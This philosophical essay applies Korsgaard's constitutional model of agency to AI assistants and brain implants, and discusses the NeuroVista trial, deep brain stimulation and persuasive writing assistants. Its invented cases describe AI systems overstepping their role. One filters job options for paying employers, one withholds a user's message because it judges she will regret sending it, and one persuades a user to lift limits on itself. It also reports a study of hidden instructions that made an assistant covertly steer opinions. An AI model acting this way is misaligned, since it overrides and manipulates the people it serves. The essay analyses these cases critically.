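Korsgaard bases a theory of action on this comparison in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008, first published in 1999). She contrasts two models of what happens when reason and desire conflict.

On the Combat Model, reason and passion are two forces, and the stronger one moves the person. David Hume, who described this as the usual view, replied that reason isn't a force, so there is no fight. Korsgaard thinks he should first have asked where the person is in this picture. If actions are only the outcome of a struggle between forces, it is hard to say how they differ from blushes or spasms. Adding a person who chooses between the two sides doesn't help. If that person is on neither side, she has no principle to choose by, and if she is on the side of reason, it is unclear how she could choose passion.

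On the Constitutional Model, the parts differ in their jobs, not just in their strength. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. This happens even when there is no conflict, since a thirsty woman who drinks has in effect said yes to her thirst. An act is the person's own when it results from the whole procedure. Similarly, if a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta hasn't gone to war unless the attacker was a soldier acting on the rulers' orders. Korsgaard thinks people identify with their constitution as a whole, and that reason should decide because the constitution gives it that job.

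The authority of such a procedure doesn't depend on good results. A jury's acquittal stands even if new evidence shows the defendant was guilty, and the winner of an election takes office even if a rival would have governed better. Korsgaard argues that a group needs procedures to act as one. On this view, a part of a person doesn't gain the right to decide just by being good at deciding.

### Why action needs one agent

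Korsgaard gives a practical argument for the unity of a person in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, a reply to Derek Parfit. Parfit held that a person's existence consists in nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. Korsgaard starts from the fact that a person has only one body to act with, and doesn't look for anything deeper that unites these elements. After surgeons cut the nerves connecting the two halves of one patient's brain, one of his hands tried to hug his wife while the other pushed her away. If the two halves of a brain always directed the body differently, neither could get anything done.

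A person who deliberates also has to think of herself as a single agent. She looks for reasons to act on one of her desires, rather than waiting to see which proves strongest, and regards her way of choosing as her own. She has to think beyond the present too, because careers, friendships and even exercise routines take time. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

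In her paper on Plato and Kant, Korsgaard also argues that this way of choosing must be a principle that applies beyond the present occasion. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, Hinchman (2010) divides the argument into two steps.

1. To act, a person must regard herself as the cause of what she does, and not another person or some incentive in her, such as the prospect of pleasure.
2. If she acts on an incentive for this one occasion, with no implications for any other, she identifies with it completely and can no longer distinguish herself from it. There is then only a series of impulses, with nobody who chooses among them.

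The principle can be very specific, and a person can revise it. Someone may decide to become a doctor simply because she wants to, and then realise that this is a good reason only if society needs doctors. She adds that condition and continues to act on the revised principle. Korsgaard calls such a principle provisionally universal, because it covers every case of its kind unless there is a good reason for an exception.

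Korsgaard argues that people constitute themselves by acting. This may seem circular, since somebody has to be there to act, but her comparison between a nation and a state helps explain it. A nation, as she uses the word, is a group of people with a shared history and traditions. It becomes a state when its members adopt a way to settle conflicts and make decisions. The people existed before, but they weren't yet a single agent that could sign a treaty. In the same way, a human being already has a body and desires, and she organises them into an agent by deciding what to do.

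Hinchman doubts that a person who commits herself has to share a principle with the self who will later act. In his view, she aims at unity with the perspective she will have later still, when she looks back on both the decision and the action. A man who resolves to swim in a cold lake may find no reason to go in once he is at the edge, but what matters is how he will see his resolution after the swim. This account is plausible for many resolutions, and it still requires the person to rely on herself over time.

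### Only a member can revolt

A foreign army that takes a city conquers it, while a general who turns his own troops on the government revolts. He can revolt because he already has a command and soldiers who obey him, and the revolt is no reason to think he was a foreigner. Plato's kind of injustice therefore requires the threat to come from a part of what it threatens. If an AI component threatens a person in this way, the threat can't show that the component is outside her, because it depends on the component's having a place within her.

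This result is surprising for a theory that emphasizes unity so heavily. But the theory requires the whole to be unified, and doesn't require each part to promote that unity. Appetite belongs to the soul even though it doesn't rule and doesn't always obey. An AI component could similarly belong to a person by having a role in her procedure for deciding, without being part of what governs her.

When a system takes a decision out of a person's hands, this doesn't prove that it was ever part of her. Korsgaard says that usurpation means taking over someone else's role in a procedure, as when a president goes to war without the approval that the constitution requires from congress. An impostor who sneaks onto a jury also takes over someone's role, even though he has none of his own in the procedure. Whether the system was part of the person depends on whether it was already doing some of her thinking.

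A further difficulty arises if the usurper wins completely. Korsgaard says that when someone's constitution breaks down, no person is left. A component that destroyed a person's constitution would then belong to nobody, and nobody would own what it did. But this difficulty arises only after the harm has happened. Until then, the person still exists, so the component can belong to them and threaten them, just as a tumour that kills a patient is part of a living body until the patient dies.

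An agent may also remain after one part of the soul takes over completely. The worst soul that Plato describes is the tyrannical one, in which a single obsession makes everything else serve it. Korsgaard compares this obsession to a delusion around which a psychotic person can organise everything else, but only by losing touch with reality. Such a person can still make plans and carry them out. Korsgaard admits that she needs to explain more fully why this doesn't count as successful unity. Without that explanation, it seems that usurpation can leave either no agent or an agent ruled by the usurper. If the usurper is a commercial product, the second outcome seems more likely, because a company earns little from customers who are too disorganised to buy anything.

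### The Russian nobleman

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and persons*, tells the story of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can't revoke without his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of her husband as the man who asked for this promise, and of the later man only as his corrupted successor. He does lose them, and asks her to revoke the document. She refuses, because she made her promise to the earlier man and thinks the later one can't release her from it.

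Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) treats the nobleman as a person divided against himself, and her account of commitment explains why. According to Hinchman, she holds that people who form an intention identify with a principle they expect will still guide them when they act. The young nobleman doubts that his principle will. To that extent he is arranging for the land to be given away rather than intending to give it away, and he treats his older self as an obstacle, much as he might treat a greedy brother. His wife can't simply take her husband's side, because the conflict is between his younger and older selves.

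Korsgaard makes a related point about torture. A just person may break under torture and betray a secret, and this doesn't show that she was never committed to justice. But she can't decide in advance to be just unless someone tortures her, because that would not be a commitment to justice. People can turn out to be things they could not have chosen to be. By the same reasoning, the nobleman's ideals may fade, but he can't treat this as settled while deciding what to do with the land.

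This seems too hard on him. Wealth does change people, and someone who knows this can take precautions without going to war with himself. Much depends on how he changes. Korsgaard holds that a person can change drastically and remain the same agent if she brings about the change herself, but not if wholly external forces impose it. She also thinks that the beliefs and desires people have arrived at or endorsed are more truly their own than those they have never examined. If the older nobleman has studied the matter and concluded that moneylenders would soon take the land from the peasants, his wife should listen to him, but if he has only grown used to having servants, his younger self has the better claim.

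### Setting limits on an AI component in advance

People who limit what an AI component may do are often in a simpler position than the nobleman. Suppose Ruth, whose shopping assistant tempted her late at night, tells it never to spend more than fifty pounds without asking her. The rule restricts the assistant and leaves Ruth as free as before. She is doing what people who write a constitution do when they define the powers of an office.

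The nobleman's problem arises only if the limit also binds Ruth. She might tell the assistant to refuse every purchase after ten at night, even if she insists. She expects to want the coat at eleven and to be glad by breakfast that the assistant refused. Korsgaard could say the assistant helps her carry out a principle she holds both before and after the temptation. Hinchman's view supports the same conclusion, because Ruth will approve of the rule when she looks back on the evening.

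The case would be different if Ruth told the assistant to hold her to this year's budget for life, whatever she said later. The assistant would then have the role of the nobleman's wife. If Ruth asked for more money at seventy, it would have to refuse her or decide whether she was still the woman who had set the limit, and either would give a shopping assistant authority over how she may change.

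A limit can bind without being permanent. Schaab argues in *Binding Oneself* that a duty to oneself is owed to one's present self, who can waive it, and that such a duty can still be binding. Similarly, Ruth might allow herself to lift the limit after waiting a week. That would keep her from lifting it on a tired evening and still let her change her mind. But the assistant could spend months persuading her to lift it, as it once persuaded her that her thrift was fear. A well-designed constitution doesn't let officials decide the extent of their own power. For the same reason, the assistant should have no part in Ruth's decision about its limits, including choosing what she reads on the subject.

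### When a component exceeds its role

Korsgaard's account allows a device to have a role in a person's constitution. She says the human body is the basic unit of agency only given present technology. She also says that even two people can become a single agent for a particular activity if they communicate well enough to coordinate what they do. She doesn't discuss AI components, but an invented example shows how her model applies to them. Nadia is looking for a new job and has relied for years on an AI system for help with decisions.

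At first the system only advises. Nadia describes two job offers, and it recommends the one with lower pay and better training. In Korsgaard's terms, the system has made a proposal, and Nadia still has to decide. Even if the advice is bad or serves the company that made the system, the system has not taken over her role of deciding.

Korsgaard's example of someone who follows advice too readily is Harriet, whom she models on Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet is a free adult with normal powers of reflection, but whenever she has to make an important decision, she asks Emma what to do and then does it. She governs herself in a formal sense, since she chooses to obey, but Korsgaard considers her choices defective because she gets her law from someone else. If Nadia treats her system this way, she has given up her role without the system taking it from her. The system exceeds its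 role as adviser when it works to make her obey, for instance by hiding the strengths of the other offer or waiting until she is too tired to argue.

Next, Nadia lets the system filter her options, and it shows her ten of four hundred vacancies. Some filtering is unavoidable, and her own attention does much of it. As long as the system applies conditions she has chosen, such as a minimum salary and a maximum journey to work, it is carrying out her decisions. It exceeds its role when it adds a condition she wouldn't accept, such as leaving out employers that haven't paid to appear. It has then decided which jobs are worth considering, which was her decision to make. Cloud-Otto lost some of his self-government in much the same way when an update replaced his list of destinations.

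A hostile filter is harder to notice than a hostile adviser because the rest of the procedure stays in place. Nadia still compares the ten jobs carefully, chooses one and applies for it. She can truthfully say that nobody told her what to do. The filter is like a city official who lets the rulers debate freely but secretly destroys most petitions before they reach the rulers.

Finally, Nadia lets the system decide some things for her. It replies to recruiters, arranges interviews and turns down jobs that pay less than her minimum salary. This isn't usurpation either, because governments also delegate decisions to officials. If Nadia has given the system this power and can take it back, its decisions can be her own, as a soldier's attack can be an act of Sparta. The system exceeds its role when it decides something she hasn't delegated, such as whether to accept an offer, or when it prevents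 her from withdrawing its authority.

The system can also exceed its role when carrying out a decision. Suppose Nadia decides to turn down a job, and the system never sends her message because it predicts that she will regret the decision. The prediction may be right, and she may be happy in the job ten years later, but by Korsgaard's standard the system has still usurped her role. An official who ignored an election result would likewise usurp the voters' role, even if the losing candidate made a better president. Nadia might forgive the system, or even give it the authority to overrule her in future, but neither would show that it had that authority at the time.

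### Bad actions and unified villains

On Korsgaard's theory, it is hard to see how unjust people could be to blame for what they do. If people act only when they have a properly ordered constitution, an unjust person can't act at all, and what look like that person's actions are only the effects of forces within them. Kant's ethics has the same difficulty, because he sometimes seems to say that actions are free only if they follow the categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on principles that one could will as universal laws.

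Korsgaard replies that bad actions are defective actions. A house is a shelter that people can live in, so a house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house. Its builder did the same thing as a good builder, but badly. A legislature can likewise follow all its procedures and pass an unjust law. Plato describes souls between the just soul and the soul in complete collapse, which follow the wrong principle and hold together as long as circumstances allow. A man who lives for honour may act well for years and then be unable to surrender when surrender would save his city.

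Someone who follows whichever desire comes next depends even more on luck. Korsgaard imagines a student, Jeremy, who sits down to prepare for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. The sight of a book draws him towards a shop, where he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home before the beer arrives, but his head hurts too much for him to study.

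Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, defends the theory by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Constitutive rules, such as the rules of chess, make an activity possible, while regulative rules, such as table manners, guide an activity people could do without them. Pauer-Studer applies both ideas to the categorical imperative and concludes that an autonomous agent can violate it.

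If either reply succeeds, a decision that a component has distorted can still be the person's own. Nadia chose from a dishonest list, so her choice was defective, but she made it. The replies do less to show that unity requires morality. A careful embezzler may lead a much more orderly life than Jeremy. Korsgaard acknowledges the objection that a consistent egoist might be unified, and says that a full answer depends on whether egoism can be a coherent principle. Her account of usurpation doesn't depend on the answer, because an AI component could take over the embezzler's decisions too.

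### Agents and "shmagents"

David Enoch raised another objection in his 2006 paper *Agency, Shmagency*. Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent without meeting certain standards. A sceptic can reply that he doesn't care about being an agent. He is content to be a "shmagent", who does things very like actions without trying to meet those standards. Enoch compares this to chess. Even if trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess, this gives nobody a reason to do it unless they have a reason to play.

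Korsgaard answers that people can't avoid acting. They can refuse to play chess, but if they decide to do nothing, they have still made a decision. Other defenders of this kind of theory, such as Luca Ferrero, add that the sceptic is already exercising agency when he asks for a reason to be an agent. Enoch doesn't think this is enough, because a person who could never leave a chess game might still ask why she should care about playing it well.

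The objection matters in practice if Nadia wants to hand over as much of her life as she can. She might say that the system chooses better jobs than she does, and that she doesn't mind being less of an agent. Korsgaard can reply that handing over control is itself an action. But Nadia has to take that action only once, and the system could then make every decision about her career. Even if nobody can escape agency altogether, people can exercise it over more or less of their lives. Korsgaard's theory can explain what Nadia would be giving up, but it doesn't follow from her being unable to avoid acting that she ought to keep the control she has.

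### How much unity do people have?

Real people are also much less unified than Plato's just man, who remains in command of himself even under torture. A surgeon may be devoted to both her patients and her daughter without ever working out a principle for choosing between them. Sometimes she stays late at the hospital and sometimes she goes home. She feels guilty either way, but she is clearly acting.

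Korsgaard can accept most of this. Her practical argument requires people to resolve their conflicts well enough to act, but the conflicts can remain. The split-brain patients seem normally unified in daily life because the surgically separated halves of their brains communicate in other ways. When one half turns the neck to look at something, the other feels the movement and looks too. People have to keep renewing this kind of unity, and they often do so by makeshift means.

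But the argument then supports less than Korsgaard wants. A person has one body and has to do something with it, so she needs enough unity to act now. Her long-term projects require some unity over the years. Neither fact shows that she needs a constitution that would survive every possible pressure. Korsgaard argues that nobody can choose in advance to fall apart under certain conditions, but the surgeon lives with divided loyalties because she loves her daughter and is good at her job, not because she chose them as a way of life.

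If a person needs only enough unity to act, few components threaten their existence. An AI calendar that books the surgeon for an operation during her daughter's concert makes her conflict worse, but she is still one person who has to decide where to go. If anything short of Plato's ideal were a loss of the person, almost every distracting app would endanger its user's existence.

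## Brain implants felt as oneself or as a controlling force

Ruth's assistant, H.'s earpiece and Nadia's adviser are all invented. In 2010 a research team in Melbourne began testing a real AI component, an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. One patient later said the device had become her. Another said it made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do.

### The seizure-prediction trial

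NeuroVista, a company in Seattle, made the implant. A surgeon laid sixteen electrodes on the surface of the patient's brain and ran wires under the skin to a unit in the chest, which sent recordings of brain activity to a hand-held device. Computers in a laboratory analysed the recordings to find which patterns came before that patient's seizures. When a seizure seemed likely, the hand-held device beeped and showed a red light. The patient still had to decide whether to take a pill, go somewhere safe or carry on, because the device didn't stimulate the brain or release medicine.

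Fifteen people whose epilepsy did not respond to medication received the implant. Ten completed the trial, and the device was remarkably effective for three of them, according to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a 2021 New Yorker article. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen, five in person for about an hour each and one by email.

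| Patient | View of the epilepsy | Effect on confidence and control | The device and the self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seizures interrupted life | Felt more in control and could "push on" | Did not feel changed as a person |
| 2 | Part of the patient | Had the confidence to do unaccustomed things | Thought the effects followed naturally from the algorithm's development |
| 3 | Pretended it didn't exist | Felt she had no control | Felt different from everyone else and became depressed |
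| 4 | Part of the patient | Ignored the device | Did not consider it an integral part |
| 5 | Part of the patient | Felt more confident in some respects | Reported nothing |
| 6 | An opponent that caused anguish and teasing | Felt able to do anything | "It became me" |

Four of the six patients gained confidence or control, but only Patient 6 came to feel that the device was part of her. Three of the six said their epilepsy was part of them, so they evidently did not find it odd that something harmful could be part of them. Patient 6 saw her epilepsy as an opponent, although her seizures came from her own brain, as theirs did.

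### "It became me" and "I had no control"

Patient 6 told the interviewer that the device was "like an alien at first", but she also said, "With this device I found myself." She grew used to having it beside her at night, like a teddy bear, and carrying it wherever she went. She could bake and take a bath safely, and make decisions without worrying about what might happen.

Patient 3 had lived with seizures since she was sixteen. Her device was always beeping and always red. Before the trial she had felt strange only during a seizure, but now she felt strange all the time. She became depressed, and recognised the feeling because she had been depressed before.

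Gilbert and colleagues think the warnings clashed with her picture of herself as someone who didn't really have epilepsy. They suggest that doctors may sometimes be right to refuse such an implant to people who already struggle to fit their illness into their self-image. Hannah Galvin, who has spoken about the trial under her own name, gave a very similar account. She felt as if someone else were in her head. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, her device was working correctly, predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known she was having.

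The number of warnings may explain the patients' different reactions as much as self-image does. A warning is useful if it distinguishes more dangerous moments from less dangerous ones. A patient who occasionally sees a red light can take a pill when it appears, but if the light is nearly always red, she learns only that she is ill. In Jaeggi's terms, she then can't make the device her own because there is so little she can do with it. We can't tell which explanation is right from two patients at opposite extremes.

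Patient 3's device gave her information about an illness that did interfere with her control, and the information seems to have made her depressed. Her feeling of being without control was a good guide to how badly the device was affecting her, but not to how it worked, since it never made her do anything.

This evidence comes from what six people remembered. Gilbert and colleagues don't generalise from it, and they say they can't isolate what caused the changes. They also say that patients' descriptions of themselves can't be assumed to be accurate, and they treat Patient 6's feeling that nothing could stop her as a distorted view of her abilities. The sample may also leave out some of the unhappiest people, because Gilbert has noticed that he sometimes stops hearing from patients who did badly in such trials.

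### Rita Leggett loses her device

Patient 6 is evidently Rita Leggett, who was forty-nine when she received her implant and had been having about three seizures a month. The device gave her about fifteen minutes' warning, enough time to take a drug that prevented the seizure. She had no seizures during the two-year trial.

In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money. The implant's battery lasted only three years, and nobody would be there to help if a wire broke or the site became infected. Leggett tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. The company refused, and she was the last participant to have hers taken out.

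Her seizures came back, but in time she learned to recognise a "flip-floppy" feeling that came before them, and she now takes medication when she notices it. By the time The New Yorker interviewed her in 2020, she was free of seizures again. But she still wept when she talked about the device, and said she would love to have another.

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, interviewed one patient over six years and concluded that removal had robbed her of abilities the implant had given her. The argument that this harmed her person, and not only her comfort or her health, has roughly these steps:

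1. The device gave Leggett new abilities to plan, decide and regulate her life.
2. She relied on it so closely that it became part of her.
3. Taking away part of a person without free consent or medical need harms that person.
4. So the removal harmed her person.

Ienca compared the surgeons' removal of the brain implant to removing an organ without consent. The argument resembles Carter and Palermos's claim that damaging an integrated device can be an assault, although the surgeons removed the device rather than tampering with it.

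The claim that the device was part of Leggett is the hardest to establish. Its electrodes were inside her skull, but its predictions reached her as a light she had to see. Adams and Aizawa could accept an artificial circuit in the brain as part of a mind and still regard this device as an alarm. A defender of the claim could reply that the flip-floppy feeling now does the same job, and everyone would count noticing that feeling as part of her mental life. The parity principle implies that the device should count too. But when Leggett isn't sure about the feeling, she sometimes asks her husband, and few people would say he is part of her mind.

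In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (2024), Cassinadri and Ienca think it is legitimate to describe the device either as a constitutive part of the patient's mind or as a causal support for abilities located in her brain. In *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, they argue that removing it wronged her either way. Even if her mind was entirely in her brain, she lost something it depended on and suffered great distress, and if her mind extended into the device, she also lost part of herself.

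They add that the extended view fits how Leggett saw herself and supports stricter duties for the people who run trials. It may do both, but neither is a reason to think the view is true. A violinist may be mistaken in feeling that her violin is part of her, but a thief who steals it still does her a grave wrong.

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook also considered the bolder idea that merging with the device produced a new person, whom the company then failed to preserve. But if the implant created someone new, it also ended the existence of the woman who had agreed to the operation, which would be a much stronger objection to implanting the device than to removing it. Leggett also says that she misses her device, which she can do only if she is the person who had it.

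### When the threat is withdrawal

A component can threaten a person by what it does, but also by stopping, as a failing heart or kidney does. When an implant stops, the danger can be immediate. Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, reviewed a hundred publications and found reports of a few people with Parkinson's disease who nearly died in severe crises after losing their stimulators. Such patients can be in danger without the device whether or not they feel it is part of them.

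If the device is part of the person, losing it is worse, so being part of the person makes the threat greater instead of protecting against it. The threat can come from the device itself when its battery runs down, just as a threat can come from the body when the heart fails. It can also come from outside, because a company that decides to stop replacing batteries can take away part of a person.

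Tubig and Gilbert (2023), in *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again*, point out that surgeons need a patient's consent to remove an implant, but a company can refuse to support it. Cassinadri and Ienca think this made Leggett's choice coercive, because keeping an unsupported device would have endangered her. Tubig and Gilbert contrast her position with that of people with pacemakers, which any hospital with a cardiology service can look after. The difference is due to the services available, not how closely the device is joined to the person.

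Leggett had joined an experiment, and participants can lose their implants when a trial ends. One developer interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* called the loss of access after early trials a grey area, because researchers tell participants many times that they may not benefit and the participants still consent. The account of a paralysed man whom Tubig and Gilbert interviewed partly supports this view. His implant restored some movement in his right arm, and he had always known it was temporary. But he thought that for someone who expected to keep such a device, losing it would be like having the spinal injury again.

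Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, accept that consent given before a brain implant is put in can be valid, but doubt that it settles whether doctors may remove the implant years later. Beforehand, the patient can't know what it will be like to live with the implant, and by the time of removal it may have become part of how she acts. They compare the earlier consent to an advance directive, which doctors don't normally enforce against a competent patient who has changed her mind. They propose asking for consent again at intervals, and letting participants leave a study without giving up the implant.

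Zhao and Lin side with the later self, the reverse of the Russian nobleman's case. That seems right where only the patient's body is at stake. But a duty to maintain the device for life needs some basis beyond the patient's change of mind, such as the benefit that the researchers got from her participation. Even then, a bankrupt company can't carry it out. The question will soon concern more people. Zhao and Lin report that in March 2026 China became the first country to approve an invasive brain-computer interface for ordinary clinical use, a system that helps people with paralysis move a hand.

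### Deep brain stimulation and feeling like a robot

Deep brain stimulation intervenes more directly than NeuroVista's implant did. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a pulse generator in the chest sends current to them. Tens of thousands of people have had the treatment for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and most of those with Parkinson's improve.

Some patients with brain implants also feel strange. In 2006, a French team, Schüpbach and colleagues, published a study of patients whose operations had otherwise succeeded. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, quotes two of their remarks: "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll." The New Yorker article reports that within two years, 65 per cent of the patients had seen their marriage or relationship break down and 64 per cent wanted to leave their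 careers. Their intellect was unchanged, and their anxiety and depression were no worse than before.

Gilbert suspected that these patients had built their relationships around their illness, and that the relationships failed because the stimulator relieved it. He later studied 17 people with deep brain stimulators and found that those who had felt more alienated by their illness before the operation felt more estranged from themselves afterwards.

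That result is hard to interpret because Gilbert and colleagues use "self-estrangement" for pleasant changes as well as distressing ones. Patient 6, who hated her epilepsy and then felt that she had found herself, would count as a pleasant case. A study of 17 people also can't show whether alienation from illness causes the later estrangement, or whether some people tend to feel at odds with themselves both before and after surgery.

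Several researchers think the literature overemphasizes personality changes. Richter objects to a paper that drew its conclusions from one patient's testimony. Tubig and Gilbert admit that writers often conflate personality, identity, autonomy and authenticity, which makes it unclear what the implant is supposed to have changed. Of the hundred publications that Vooijs and colleagues reviewed, only seven made identity an integral part of the discussion. In one trial they cite, temporary changes in behaviour, mostly confusion, followed 4.2 per cent of procedures. The studies that reported psychological harm after an implant's removal had rarely assessed patients thoroughly before implantation, so nobody can say how much the device changed them.

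Gilbert and his colleagues also cautioned in 2017 that no study should claim to predict a personality change from the implant alone. These criticisms make it unsafe to assume that feeling like a robot is common among patients, or that the current caused it, but they don't show that the patients who felt that way were wrong about their own feelings.

### Stimulators that adjust themselves

Older brain stimulators deliver the same current until somebody changes the settings, while adaptive ones measure brain activity and adjust themselves. According to *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), adaptive stimulators are already used for movement disorders and can steady symptoms and reduce side effects in ways that constant stimulation can't. Typically, a small program learns how one patient's brain responds. It tracks the strength of a rhythm in the subthalamic nucleus, a region deep in the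 brain, and sets the voltage or frequency accordingly. *Superintelligence Superintimate* reports that each decision takes less than ten milliseconds. The program has to be simple because the implant has little power to run it.

The use of brain implants for mental illness is at an earlier stage. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes a woman who had had depression since childhood and had tried several antidepressants without success. Her implant monitored regions of her brain linked to her symptoms and stimulated them only when their activity crossed a threshold.

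This device is a better candidate for part of a mind than Leggett's, because the woman doesn't have to look at a light or press a button for it to work. It resembles Diva's circuit, which even critics of the extended mind accept as a possible part of a mind. The implant may still not do any of her thinking. If it calms a circuit much as a well-timed dose of a drug would, it affects her mood without being part of the process that produces it. But if regulating mood is part of what a healthy mind does, and the implant now does some of that, the parity principle favours counting it as part of her mind.

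Nobody can approve an adjustment that takes ten milliseconds, but nobody approves the brain's own adjustments either, so this alone doesn't threaten self-government. It matters more who decides the program's goal. A patient and her doctor will probably agree that less tremor is better, but a goal for mood is harder to agree on. Vooijs and colleagues mention a woman whose stimulator did nothing for her obsessive-compulsive disorder but made her noticeably happier, and she asked to keep it running. Her treatment would be a failure if the program's goal were to reduce her symptoms, but a success if it were to make her happy.

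Even the patient may not know what to ask for. In Science News' *What's it like to live with deep brain stimulation for depression?*, a psychologist who works with people treated for depression says they often have to relearn the difference between depression and everyday sadness. A device that treated every low mood as a symptom might take away feelings the patient had good reason to have.

Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, allows that a device might extend someone's mind and also manipulate that person, so one part of a mind could threaten the rest. In such a conflict, he would give stronger protection to the "organism-bound" self, the part of the mind that depends on the body alone. There is a practical reason to rank parts by location, though doing so may seem arbitrary. The organism can usually survive without the device, as Leggett did, but the device can't think,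 plan or suffer without the organism.

### An outsider acting through an implant

A harmful implant is different from a harmless one that somebody else controls. In *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) discuss "brainjacking", the unauthorised control of brain implants. They knew of no such attack on a deep brain stimulator, but thought one plausible enough to examine through three imagined patients.

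Alex has Parkinson's disease, and his brain stimulator works very well until a malicious stranger gains control of it. Carl has the same disease, but stimulation has the rare side effect of making him behave hypersexually. He knows this, so he uses the stimulator only at home. A stranger turns it on while he is running errands in town, and he sexually harasses someone.

Alex would not be in danger without the stranger. The stimulator may be part of him, but it is only the stranger's means of threatening him. Similarly, a virus uses a patient's own cells to copy itself, but the infection comes from outside.

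Carl's stimulator has a harmful side effect, but he had made the device fairly safe by choosing when and where to use it. The stranger took that choice away. So the threat to Carl comes both from a fault in how the stimulator affects his brain and from a person who exploits that fault. Removing the stranger would let Carl take his precautions again, but the side effect would remain.

Cloud-Otto's app falls between these cases. The company that changed it was an outsider, but it had the right to update its own software, and the harm continued every day without further instructions. Similarly, someone outside could choose a bad aim for an adaptive stimulator, which would then do the harm by itself. Better security would have protected Alex, but it would not help a patient whose device was working as its maker intended.

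Pugh and colleagues' other patient, Betty, has severe anorexia. Stimulation seems to improve her eating, but she grows reluctant to continue because she regards anorexia as part of her identity. Her worried parents consider taking control of the stimulator. On Frankfurt's theory, if Betty wholeheartedly identifies with her wish not to eat, that wish is fully hers, even though it may kill her. The treatment that could save her feels like an intrusion.

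Pugh and colleagues argue that unauthorised control does not always reduce autonomy and might, in some circumstances, strengthen certain aspects of it. Someone whose illness has damaged her ability to deliberate might deliberate better with the stimulation on. But even if Betty's parents helped her in this way, they would be deciding for her. If she later thanked them, her gratitude would not settle the matter, just as Ruth's gratitude to her assistant did not.

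### What felt ownership shows

People sometimes feel that a device is part of them because it works smoothly. Zhao and Lin quote a woman who learned to control a robotic arm through a brain-computer interface and began to say she had moved her own arm instead of the robotic arm. Another user was annoyed with herself when the system carried out a wrong command, because she assumed she hadn't concentrated. Such feelings are weak evidence that a device has become part of how a person acts. They tend to come with practice and reliable control, but people can also feel in control of things they don't control, and the second user may have been blaming herself for the machine's mistake.

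The feeling can also outlast the device. Years after the operation, Leggett said of her implant, "It's like it's there but it's not there." People who have lost an arm often describe something similar, so the feeling doesn't show that the device is still part of the person.

A device that doesn't feel like part of oneself isn't necessarily separate, either. Patient 1 gained confidence and control without feeling changed, and most people feel nothing about the parts of their brains that keep them upright. Cassinadri gives the feeling of incorporation as one of several reasons for saying that the implant extended Leggett's self, and says that the same kind of device estranged a similar patient. Relying on the feeling is reasonable for the self, if the self includes how people understand who they are. But it would be a mistake to use the same test to decide whether a device is part of the mind's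 workings, because it might do some of a person's remembering or regulating even if they hate it.

A feeling of ownership is an even less reliable sign of safety. Gilbert's slides, *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy*, list a case that Bejjani and colleagues reported in 1999 among the psychiatric effects of neural implants. A fully alert patient began to cry and spoke of guilt and hopelessness. When someone asked whether she was in pain, she said no, she was fed up with life. She didn't complain that anything was controlling her. If the implant caused her despair, the despair didn't feel to her as if it came from an implant, whereas Schüpbach's patients felt like robots while their devices were helping them to move.

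Richter points out that those patients can feel like robots only if they still have a self to which the robot's movements seem foreign. The complaint is therefore some evidence that the person who governs is still there and still judging. The absence of complaint is not evidence that all is well, since Ruth too stopped complaining once her assistant had changed her judgement. A person may also be barely able to detect a change in himself. Carl doesn't feel very different after the stimulation stops, and he wonders whether he is his right self now.

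Other people may notice what the patient can't. The New Yorker article describes a woman who became impulsive after her implant and walked ten kilometres to an appointment nine days after surgery. Her family found her unrecognisable and told her they grieved for the woman she had been. They could see that she had changed, but their grief didn't establish whether the change was a side effect of the implant or what she would have been like all along without the illness.

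## Writing and reasoning assistants that change what people think

In the hypothetical case of Ruth, an assistant changed her values over two years, and she believed the changes came from her own thinking. Real assistants have changed people's opinions in experiments, though usually within minutes and by much less, and many participants didn't notice.

### Suggestions that lean one way

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. They could press a key to accept a suggestion, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for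 about half of these people and oppose it for the rest.

Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the hostile assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. That is unsurprising, since some of the words were the assistant's. The more interesting result comes from a survey that participants answered afterwards, without the assistant. Among unaided writers, 35 per cent said social media was good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the hostile one. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.)

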